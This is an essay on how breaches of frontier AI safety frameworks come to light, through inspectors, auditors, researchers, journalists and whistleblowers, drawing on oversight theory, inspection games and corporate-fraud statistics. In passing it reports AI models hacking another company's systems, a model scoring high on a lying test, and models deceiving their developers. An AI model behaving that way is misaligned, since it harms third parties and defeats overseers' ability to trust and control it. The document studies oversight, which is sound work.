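# Why AI oversight may depend on outside researchers and whistleblowers rather than inspectors

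## Who can discover that an AI company has broken a rule

Frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For several years they decided for themselves which dangers to test for and how much to tell the public about the results. Laws now govern part of this work, but authorities cannot enforce a law until somebody discovers a violation. Officials sometimes discover violations through inspections and sometimes learn of them from employees, journalists, academics or people who were harmed. Some laws would hardly work without such people. Whether AI oversight also relies on them depends first on who is able to notice a violation.

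### What the rules cover

Most of the new duties concern a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what result would count as alarming, and what it would then do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have comparable rules. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must also cover how the company secures its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk tests and their results. It has fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a loss of control and certain cases of a model deceiving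 its own developer.

Companies, not the state, write the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Before SB 53, public bodies often had nothing to check those claims against. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that a company could release a model without following its own safety protocol and break no existing law. The same conduct can now cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

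Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test the finished version of every new model for whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Close to the release date, the safety team has tested an early version and found nothing alarming. It skips the test on the finished model, which has had two more months of training. In the report it publishes at release, the company says it assessed biological risk "in line with our framework". Nobody is hurt, but the company has broken its framework and has probably also made a misleading statement, unless it can show good faith. It has no duty to report the skipped test, because that is not a critical safety incident.

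### Who could notice the skipped test

The developer itself is the obvious candidate, but only a few of its employees may know about a violation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a framework know things that senior managers, the board and most other employees do not. For example, perhaps five people know that the company never ran a required test on the finished model. Management, unlike outsiders, could order them to open their files, but it may prefer not to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

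An inspector is a public official with legal power to examine a company's premises, records, staff or systems. If a company had no log of tests on its finished model, an inspector who asked for one would find that out within an afternoon, but the inspector would have to think of asking. Supervision goes further: officials receive non-public information continuously and may act on it at their discretion, so they might notice that the log was missing from the company's regular submissions. A state attorney general can also subpoena a company's records, but normally has some suspicion before doing so.

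An auditor is a private body that checks a company against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Here a distinction that Brundage and colleagues draw matters a good deal. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, while evaluation means measuring what a model or an organisation is like. An expert hired to evaluate the finished model might run the biological test, find the model harmless, and never learn that the company had not run it. Only somebody hired to verify the company's claim would go looking for the log. Even then much depends on the evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four kinds:

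- structural evidence, such as the framework itself and the organisation chart;
- procedural evidence, such as internal reports;
- operational evidence, such as interviews with staff;
- technical evidence, such as monitoring systems and code.

An auditor who saw only the structural evidence would pass the developer. Interviews might reveal the omission, since employees sometimes tell reviewers what they have not told their managers, though they also hold back for fear of retaliation. Auditors normally get access through a contract with the company, so an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

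An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who has access to a developer's internal systems or staff under an agreement with the developer. The assessor could come across the omission by accident, in a meeting or a message thread, which is an advantage over an auditor who works through a list. But Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An embedded assessor may therefore know about the skipped test but have no right to tell anyone outside the company.

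An outside researcher investigates a company or its models without working for the company or the state. Researchers can see only the published documents and the released product, and they cannot compel a company to do anything. Their strengths are independence and numbers. Bommasani and colleagues write that thousands of people are willing to examine models, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose. They also warn that companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. A rule or promise that protects good-faith researchers from these consequences is called a safe harbour. In the example, a careful reader could compare the framework with the release report and notice that the report never specifies which version of the model the company tested, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the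 company broke a rule.

Journalists use the same public material and also have confidential sources and an audience. They often follow up what researchers find. In 2025 a watchdog called AI Lab Watch noticed that a new coding model from xAI seemed to break the company's own policy, and Drew reported this to a wider public in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the policy ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, but the coding model, released a week after the policy, scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on such breaches, but the figures in the comparison are public.

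A person or company that has been harmed may know of the harm before anyone else does, without knowing its cause. They can go to court, where a judge may order the other side to produce documents. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties cannot sue over a breach of SB 53's safety duties, so they would need a claim under another law. A skipped test may also never injure anyone, in which case there would be no injured party to discover it through a lawsuit.

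That leaves the whistleblower, a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, officials or the public. Any of the five people who know could become one. A whistleblower can name the missing test, the date and the folder where the log should be. Whistleblowers have no more power to compel anyone than researchers and journalists do, and they alone may lose their jobs for reporting. A tip is information about a possible violation that an authority receives from someone outside it, whether a company insider, a researcher or a competitor.

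Officials can legally compel the company to disclose information, but they need a reason to ask, and the staff who know about the test lack that power.

### From noticing to a penalty

"Discovering a violation" runs together several things that different people may do. Somebody notices a problem, somebody obtains proof that would stand up in court, an authority decides to act, and a court or agency imposes a sanction. For the skipped test under California's law, the stages look like this:

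| Stage | What it takes | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Spotting the vague wording in the release report, or knowing that no test took place | Any close reader of both documents; the staff involved |
| Proof | Test logs with dates and model versions, or testimony | The company; an auditor or embedded assessor with access; a whistleblower; officials with a subpoena |
| Decision to act | Opening a case and giving it staff and money | The Attorney General alone |
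| Sanction | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A court, in a case that the Attorney General brings |

Outsiders can be indispensable in the upper rows but have no formal role in the lower ones. A dispute from February 2026 roughly fits this pattern. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could notice this because the framework and the safety report were both public. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and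 relied on indirect tests. Proving a violation would therefore have required a settled reading of the framework and a closer look at the tests and expert judgements behind OpenAI's conclusion, neither of which the Midas Project could supply. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Homewood and colleagues had already warned that some commitments are so loosely worded that even a reviewer with inside access might be unable to say whether a company had kept them.

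Authorities may also need outsiders after they learn of an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident that the company had itself announced, in which its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state had served a subpoena in September, but it alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the incident, and to the company's dealings with the Attorney General's office. Even after issuing the subpoena, the office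 has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

### Would officials have found it anyway?

Officials depend on outsiders and on insiders who speak up if, without them, officials would probably have missed most violations. Where officials would have caught a violation eventually, the outsider's contribution is the time saved. The share of known violations that outsiders noticed first, regardless of who later proved or punished them, is a useful figure and often the only one available, but it doesn't show whether officials would have found those violations themselves.

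Suppose ten developers each skip a promised test, and all ten violations come to light. Outsiders or whistleblowers found eight of them first, and officials found two. If officials review every developer's test logs each January, they would have caught seven of those eight a few months later, so without outside help they would have missed one violation in ten. If there is no review, they would have missed all eight. Outsiders or whistleblowers were first in 80% of cases either way, but oversight depends on them only slightly when there is a review and severely when there isn't. Even with a review, a delay of a few months matters when people are already using the untested model.

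Counts mislead in other ways too. They leave out violations that nobody found. If thirty more developers skipped the test and kept it quiet, outsiders caught only eight cases in forty, too few to rely on. Counts also leave out violations that developers avoided because they expected an inspection, so they understate what good inspectors achieve. Credit can also go to the wrong party. A company that confesses because a reporter has started calling is counted as having reported itself, and an inspection that began with an anonymous call may be counted as routine.

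It is also hard to decide what to hold fixed in the counterfactual. If researchers stopped reading safety frameworks, the Attorney General's office might hire someone to read them. Officials may look dependent on outsiders partly because outsiders already do the work for free. No count can settle this, but evidence from places where inspections or outside scrutiny increased or disappeared comes closer, because it shows whether the number of violations found also changed.

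### Three reasons why officials might not get there first

If a whistleblower reveals the skipped test and the state had no idea, at least three explanations are possible.

Officials may lack staff and expertise. Even if the law entitles them to the test logs, they may not have time to read them or might not recognise that the version number is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they write that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are "often the first to identify technological harms", and connect this with limited government resources.

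Officials may lack legal access to a company's records. An enforcement office may employ people who could read a test log, but if the law gives them only the published report until they have grounds for an investigation, they are in much the same position as an outside researcher until then.

Regulators may also lack the will to act. An office may have a company's logs and understand them, but not pursue the case because it is risky, the law is new or the company is important to the state. California has a financial motive of this kind. The Los Angeles Times noted that venture capital for AI, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But California also sued OpenAI, so the motive alone is weak evidence that the state is unwilling to act. When an office will not confirm an investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether it is working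 hard or doing nothing.

How outsiders can help depends on what officials lack. If officials lack staff and skill, researchers can do much of the work, as could a larger budget. If officials lack access, researchers are little help because they lack it too. Unless the law changes, only a whistleblower or an embedded assessor who is free to speak can supply the inside knowledge. If officials lack the will to act, another tip won't help by itself, and outsiders can only make inaction embarrassing or, if a law allows it, go to court themselves. These causes can overlap, since a legislature that does not want enforcement can decline to pay for staff, but there are ways to tell them apart. If staffing was the constraint, hiring more people should raise the number of violations that officials find themselves. If access was the constraint, new powers to see records should have the same effect. Well-documented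 tips that lead nowhere year after year suggest that officials lack the will.

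## Theory: when it makes sense to wait for an alarm

Even officials with enough staff, access and will may decide against inspecting. Checking a company that has done nothing wrong costs money and finds nothing, so it may be sensible to wait for a complaint if somebody else would notice a violation and report it. For AI, that depends on who would complain and how soon.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

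The US Congress creates agencies to carry out its laws and then has to find out what they are doing. Because members of Congress know far less than an agency's specialists, some scholars concluded that delegating power to an agency amounts to giving it away. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, responded by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress helps citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and steps in when they complain.

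Legislators who want to be re-elected have good reason to prefer alarms. On patrol, they would spend much of their time on matters that no voter cares about. When a constituent raises an alarm, they can claim credit for fixing the problem. The people who complain also do most of the work of monitoring. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course, Magazinnik draws the optimistic conclusion that legislators will not neglect this oversight, because it is useful to them and takes almost no effort, and that agencies are more accountable than they look.

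The argument still applies fairly well if an enforcement office replaces Congress and a developer replaces the agency. California's Attorney General is elected, has a limited budget, and can gain from suing a company that people are already angry with. SB 53 also provides some of what fire-alarm oversight needs, namely published frameworks and test results, but it does not include a private right to sue.

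Officials can also ask the company to report on itself. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that those being overseen have the information but may not want to share it. AI oversight relies heavily on self-reporting. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of the information developers share about their practices comes from deliberate disclosure, either by choice or because a rule or industry standard called for it.

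### Who would raise an alarm about an AI developer

Waiting for an alarm works if someone notices the harm, can report it, and is heard in time. Many harms from AI meet these conditions. If a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer about a refund, the customer will probably notice, can complain to anyone, and loses little if the company takes a month to fix the mistake.

Safety frameworks mostly concern a different kind of harm, and often no victim is aware of it. The skipped biological test in the earlier example hurt nobody. Suppose a security lapse raises the yearly chance of a disaster tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In 999 years out of 1,000, there will still be no disaster and nobody will have anything to complain about. Even someone who is harmed may not connect the harm with the violation. If criminals steal a model and use it to empty someone's bank account,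 the victim will report the missing money to the bank without knowing that a developer failed to protect its model weights.

Outsiders also cannot see some of a developer's most important conduct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that assessors inside a developer begin with three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. A developer may run such agents for months before any customer sees the underlying model. Until then, only its staff and any assessors it has admitted could raise an alarm, and staff have contractual and career reasons to keep quiet.

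An injured party can only raise an alarm after some of the damage is done. This delay is tolerable when a company can compensate people or withdraw a product, but much less so when a thief has copied model weights, because nobody can recall the copy. An alarm about conduct can come earlier. An employee who reports a skipped test before the release gives officials a chance to prevent the harm. Waiting for victims is therefore a poor way to oversee the gravest AI risks, but waiting for insiders could work if they do speak up.

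### When officials can believe an alarm

An alarm is of little use if officials cannot tell whether it is true. Lupia and McCubbins built a model of this problem in which an informed party tells a legislator that an agency's proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. The informant may lie. The legislator can pay to investigate, or can accept or reject the proposal on the strength of the message. The model yields four conditions that help the legislator learn something:

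- the informant would pay a penalty for lying;
- someone with knowledge has taken a visible and costly action;
- the informant and the legislator are likely to want the same outcome;
- somebody may verify the message.

Apart from some extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing the legislator learns nothing. The penalty's effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance of verification. If being caught in a false accusation would do 100 units of damage to a campaign group's reputation, and there is a 10% chance that anyone checks, the expected damage is 10 units, so the group would still gain on average from a lie worth 20.

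Resigning to make an accusation is a costly action, which makes the accusation more credible, but it can still be hard to verify. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could compare two public documents but could not examine the tests behind OpenAI's answer. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) reaches a similar result for elections. A challenger's accusations can inform voters very well, provided that voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician can call them fake, and voters often ignore them. An office that can demand and understand test logs can therefore make better use of alarms, as well as run its own patrols. Cutting inspectors because outsiders are doing the work would make the outsiders less effective too.

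### How often an inspector would have to check

Economists and mathematicians study the patrol side with inspection games. In these models, an inspector with limited resources verifies that someone keeps to a legal obligation they have an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014). According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting and environmental monitoring.

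The simplest version needs only two numbers. A company that violates a rule gains *g* if nobody checks. If an inspector does check, the company loses that gain and pays a cost *F*, which includes the fine. A company that complies gets zero. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, a violation is worth on average

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*.

The company has no reason to violate once its expected gain from violating is zero or less, which happens when *q* is at least *g*/(*g* + *F*). *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the same threshold as *g*/*p*, where a caught offender keeps the gain and *p* is the total loss from punishment.

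Suppose that skipping a test lets a developer release a model early, which is worth $10 million, and that the fine is $1 million. The threshold is 10/11, so an inspector would have to check about 91% of the time. With a fine of $90 million, the threshold is 10/100, and checking one time in ten is enough. When fines are low compared with what a company gains, the state would need something close to continuous supervision to deter a company that cares only about money. Otherwise, the law would be obeyed mainly by companies that would have behaved well anyway or that fear something besides the fine. Bad publicity also counts toward *F*, so outsiders can strengthen deterrence both by making discovery more likely and by increasing the penalty that follows.

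Checks can also miss violations. If a check finds an existing violation only 80% of the time, the required rate of checking is the old threshold divided by 0.8. This is 12.5% for the large fine and 114% for the small one, so with the small fine even checking every time would not deter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit catches a given deficiency with probability 0.32, and three annual audits catch it with probability 0.69. The book recommends better detection and better targeting over more auditors. This advice applies even more to frontier AI, because a company may release and replace a model before the second audit.

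In the full game, inspectors also respond to incentives, which creates a well-known paradox. Suppose a check costs the inspector 1 and catching a violator brings a reward of 5. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one company in five is violating. If the state raises the fine, companies at first violate less, so inspectors catch too few violators to justify the effort. They check less, and violations rise again. In equilibrium, 20% of companies violate whatever the fine is, and a larger fine reduces only the number of inspections.

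The importance of this paradox is disputed. It depends on inspectors deciding whether each check is worthwhile, so a legislature can avoid it by setting an inspection rate in law and funding it. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, and found that very high penalties do suppress crime, except when inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, where the size of the penalty made no difference. That exception bears little resemblance to frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same kind of game to AI models that check each other's work, cites further research in which rewarding inspectors changed violation rates in unexpected directions.

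Companies must also guess how often anyone will check them. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a firm that does not know whether its inspector is capable or badly constrained. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the firm thinks the two are equally likely. A capable inspector checks half the time and a constrained one checks 5% of the time, so the firm expects a check with probability 0.275. It complies, because this is above the 0.10 threshold for the $90 million fine. After four periods without a check, the firm should put the chance that the inspector is constrained at 93% and the probability of a check at 0.08. It then starts to violate, even though the inspector may be capable and trying hard. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. An audit can interrupt it even if it finds nothing, because it shows that the inspector can act. A new AI office could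 lose its deterrent effect in this way if it spends its first two years hiring and audits no one.

### Adding outsiders to inspectors

Insiders and outside researchers raise the chance of discovering a violation above what inspectors achieve alone. In an invented example, inspectors catch a given violation with probability 0.20, insiders report it with probability 0.30, and outside researchers find it with probability 0.10. If the three channels are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.504, so together they catch it about 50% of the time.

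This assumes that officials act on every tip. If they have the staff to follow up only a quarter of tips, the insiders' effective rate drops to 0.075 and the researchers' to 0.025. The probability that all three miss the violation is then 0.80 × 0.925 × 0.975, or about 0.72, so the probability that at least one catches it falls to 0.28. The threshold from the inspection game also gives the cost *F* needed to deter a violation worth $10 million in each situation.

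| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost that deters a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 0.20 | $40 million |
| All three, a quarter of tips followed up | 0.28 | about $26 million |
| All three, every tip followed up | 0.50 | about $10 million |

So most of the benefit of outsiders disappears when nobody has time to follow up their tips. In this example, doubling the inspectors' own detection rate to 0.40 while ignoring three tips in four would bring the total to 0.46, slightly less than keeping the original rate and following up every tip would achieve. Baker (2026) includes adequate staff and funding among the requirements for an AI whistleblower programme, and Savage and Hyde make the general point in *The Response to Whistleblowing by Regulators* that regulators and whistleblowers need each other.

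Assuming that the three channels detect violations independently is generous. Suppose half of all violations are conspicuous and half are well hidden. Inspectors, insiders and researchers catch the conspicuous ones with probabilities 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20, and never catch the hidden ones. Their average rates are the same as before, but together they catch 81% of the conspicuous violations, or 40% of all violations instead of 50%. In the worst case, inspectors and researchers find only what insiders would have reported, and the total is 30%. If the three channels never overlapped, it would be 60%.

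In AI oversight, different channels seem likely to fail together to some extent. A developer that misleads inspectors also has every reason to intimidate its staff and publish vague reports, so inspectors, whistleblowers and outside researchers could all miss a problem at the same company. An additional channel is most valuable when it can detect what the existing ones miss. Fifty more researchers who read published frameworks might add less than one assessor who sees how the company uses its models internally.

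### The case for relying on outsiders

Rob Wiblin argues on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that covers work on AI risks, that more employees should object loudly and sometimes resign in public, and that more journalists, experts and advocates should expose what AI companies do wrong. He argues that events are moving so fast that there will often be no time to wait for a government to act. A company can reverse a decision within days if its own staff are angry enough. Wiblin thinks this pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing people they need. This is an advocate's judgement, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works even where no law has been broken.

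Outsiders can also act when the government is captured by an industry or hostile to a particular company. Wiblin discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. By his account, only the Commerce Secretary could have sought a halt to the training of a dangerous model, and only by proving imminent risk to one federal court. He criticises the draft but accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving the executive more discretion. He thinks some officials in the Trump administration are so hostile to the company that they would probably use such powers to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. An equally hostile newspaper would have much less power to abuse, because it can't halt training.

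The third attraction is low public cost. Newspapers, universities and donors pay for most outside scrutiny, and the state pays only when it takes up a case.

Wiblin's example also shows how much outsiders rely on law. The draft would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would have removed much of the material that outside critics work from. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go to the court too, so that not everything would depend on one official, and the same reasoning is an argument against leaving oversight entirely to outsiders.

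### What relying on outsiders costs

Outside scrutiny is unpredictable. Whether a violation comes to light may depend on whether one of the five employees who know about it has savings to live on, or whether a newspaper has a reporter free. This uncertainty may keep a nervous company honest, but after a year without complaints, officials cannot tell whether companies complied or the people who knew of violations stayed silent. An inspector who has looked and found nothing has at least some evidence of compliance.

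Alarms also draw attention to harms that people notice and object to. Cameron and Gordon describe Prendergast's work on this bias. Students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but never when their mark is too high, so a professor who relies on complaints learns only about the low marks. Similarly, AI customers will complain if a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question, but not if it gives them forbidden help with a virus. A company or regulator guided by customer complaints would tend to loosen safeguards, including ones that ought to be tighter. Cameron and Gordon also discuss the opposite danger, that an informant with extreme views may raise the alarm over so many marginal cases that the people in charge stop listening.

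Such biases can then affect what officials do. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, show how uneven information from outside leads to uneven political control of a regulator. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the politicians who oversee them receive signals that are crude compared with the complexity of the field. This seems likely to happen in AI safety. A complaint that a chatbot insulted someone's daughter is a much clearer signal than a report that a company tested the wrong version of its model, and a legislator can act on it quickly.

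Waiting for an alarm saves the state money, but individuals bear part of the burden. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Wiblin suspects the reasons they were given were pretexts, while the company says there was a breach of trust. Either way, the dismissals may deter colleagues who are thinking of speaking up. People who have reported nothing can also be harmed. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, argues that whistleblower schemes give employers a reason to reject productive applicants who seem likely to report them.

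### Whether to pay for alarms

Rewards could compensate people for these risks, but in economic theory larger rewards are not always better. *Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) examines rewards that are a share of the money the state recovers. An employee who expects such a share gains by letting the fraud grow before reporting it. The chance that a colleague will report first shortens the delay but does not remove it, because stigma and damaged job prospects deter colleagues from reporting. Such a delay could be worse for AI than for ordinary fraud, where the state can still recover the money later.

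Rewards for going to the authorities also affect what employees tell their managers. Iwasaki (2025) models internal reports as preventing wrongdoing, since managers can stop it, and external reports as deterring it through punishment. In this model, the probability of internal reporting rises over some ranges of the external reward and falls over others. A legislature that sets the reward by guesswork may therefore get either more or fewer early warnings inside the company.

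Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, found that the best policy depends on why people report. They compared several psychological theories of whistleblowers' motives. In general, the best policy was neither to set penalties as high as possible nor to pursue every complaint routinely, even if pursuing it cost nothing. The reasons are easy to imagine. An engineer who wants a dangerous practice to stop, but likes her colleagues, may keep quiet if a report would bankrupt the company. A former employee who wants revenge may send in repeated trivial complaints if each is sure to set off an investigation. In the inspection game alone, a very large fine is best because it makes rare checks sufficient. But when officials rely on people like the engineer to discover violations, a larger fine may also reduce the number they hear about.

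The value of protecting whistleblowers also depends on the manager's attitude. In a model by the political scientist Ting, protection is clearly beneficial when the manager is inclined to reject projects. When the manager is inclined to approve them, protection can lead employees to work less hard, and this loss may outweigh the value of what they reveal, making a ban on whistleblowing the best policy. A developer in a hurry to release its next AI model looks more like the second manager. But the harm from a dangerous AI model falls largely on people outside the company, and a legislature that counts that harm would value the information much more than some lost effort.

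## Statistics on who first detects corporate wrongdoing

Oversight that relies on people reporting violations works only if those who know about them speak up. Most studies of how often this happens look at corporate fraud, because a large fraud at a listed company usually leads to a lawsuit and hundreds of press reports, which researchers can use to work out who noticed it first.

### Who noticed the fraud first

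Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them, and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. Law firms sue such companies almost automatically when bad news hits the share price, so few important frauds should be missing. They then removed suits that courts had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and others that looked frivolous or did not concern the company's own conduct, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such suits settle without any admission of guilt.

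To find the first detector, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the three researchers independently coded each case, and a year later the researchers recoded every case without looking at the earlier results. They looked for whoever had started the process of exposing the wrongdoing, who was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. They credited a newspaper only if its story did not attribute the information to anyone else.

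In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The other 152 cases break down as follows:

| First detector | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 12% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 10% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 10% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
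| Media | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 5% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

The SEC, the federal agency that polices this kind of fraud, was first in only 10 cases. Industry regulators, such as the agencies that oversee drugs and aviation, were first more often, even though securities fraud was not their main business. Dyck and colleagues suggest that these regulators can come across fraud while using their powers to obtain information for other purposes. This fits the idea that officials find more when they routinely see a company's records, but only loosely, because it compares many agencies combined with the SEC alone.

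Some of these figures depend heavily on how the researchers coded the cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to hide their part in exposing a fraud. The researchers therefore credited them whenever short selling had risen far above its usual level in the three months before the news broke. This rule raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues put employees at 19%, industry regulators at 16% and the media at 14%. Employees may also deserve more credit, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists or short sellers who appear in the table. But I can't see any plausible recoding that would make the SEC the main detector.

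The table does not show how far ahead of officials the first detector was, because nobody knows how much longer officials would have needed. They usually had some time to notice the fraud, since the median fraud among the 152 had lasted about 1.2 years.

The shares also changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed Enron and other scandals and gave auditors new duties, the SEC a much bigger budget and employees some protection against dismissal. Among cases that came to light through someone other than the company, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%, while the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. This suggests that officials and auditors find more when they have the money and the duty to look, but the evidence is weak because many rules changed at once and the SEC figures rest on ten cases. Employees may not have spoken up less often, since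 their share could have fallen simply because auditors and the SEC revealed more cases.

The results also depend on the sample. The company was the source in about a third of cases in this one, but Dyck and colleagues cite other work in which that share was 49% to 58% when companies had corrected their accounts and 71% when the SEC had taken action. Those samples contain much smaller companies, which fewer analysts and reporters follow. When the researchers weighted their own cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%. Frontier developers are closer to the large, famous companies that journalists like to investigate, so a count of frauds at small firms would be a poor guide to them.

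### Tips to an employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a larger and more international count every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) uses investigators' descriptions of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, and notification by law enforcement about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

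The 43%, which people often quote as proof that whistleblowers outperform inspectors, comes from a very different sample from the previous one. Occupational fraud is fraud against one's own employer, such as sending it false invoices. The employer is the victim and wants to know about it, so most of these tips went to a supervisor, a hotline or an executive, and they helped the company. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a safety test is accusing the company itself, and the managers who receive her report may be the ones who decided to skip it.

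The sample is also selective, because each investigator described only the largest case they had handled, and only if they had finished it and were reasonably sure who was responsible. It leaves out investigations that began with a vague tip and led nowhere, and frauds that nobody noticed.

Frauds detected through tips had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those detected through automated transaction monitoring and 6 months for those detected through surveillance. Part of the gap may arise because monitoring catches simpler frauds.

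### Frauds that never come to light

These statistics cover only known violations, so they omit those that nobody found or that inspections deterred. Counts based on lawsuits also omit frauds that a board stopped before they became public, which may make auditors who help stop problems early look useless.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud goes undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest US accounting firms, had audited Enron and collapsed soon after it. Andersen's other clients then came under extra scrutiny from their new auditors, who feared taking on another Enron, and from short sellers and journalists looking for the next scandal. The researchers compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between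 then and the end of 2003, so the companies could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of the scrutiny.

An invented example shows how the inference works. Suppose frauds came to light at 30 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients and at 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, the other companies must also have had 30 frauds per 1,000. Only a third of theirs came to light. In general,

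share of frauds detected in normal times = detection rate at other companies ÷ detection rate at former Andersen clients.

Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption, that fraud had been equally common, with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct for 1998 to 2000. Despite Andersen's reputation, its clients did not look worse on any of them. The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed everything, is surely too strong, which makes the estimate of normal detection too high. If new auditors and reporters found only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true rate in the example would be 37.5 per 1,000, and normal detection would be 27% instead of 33%.

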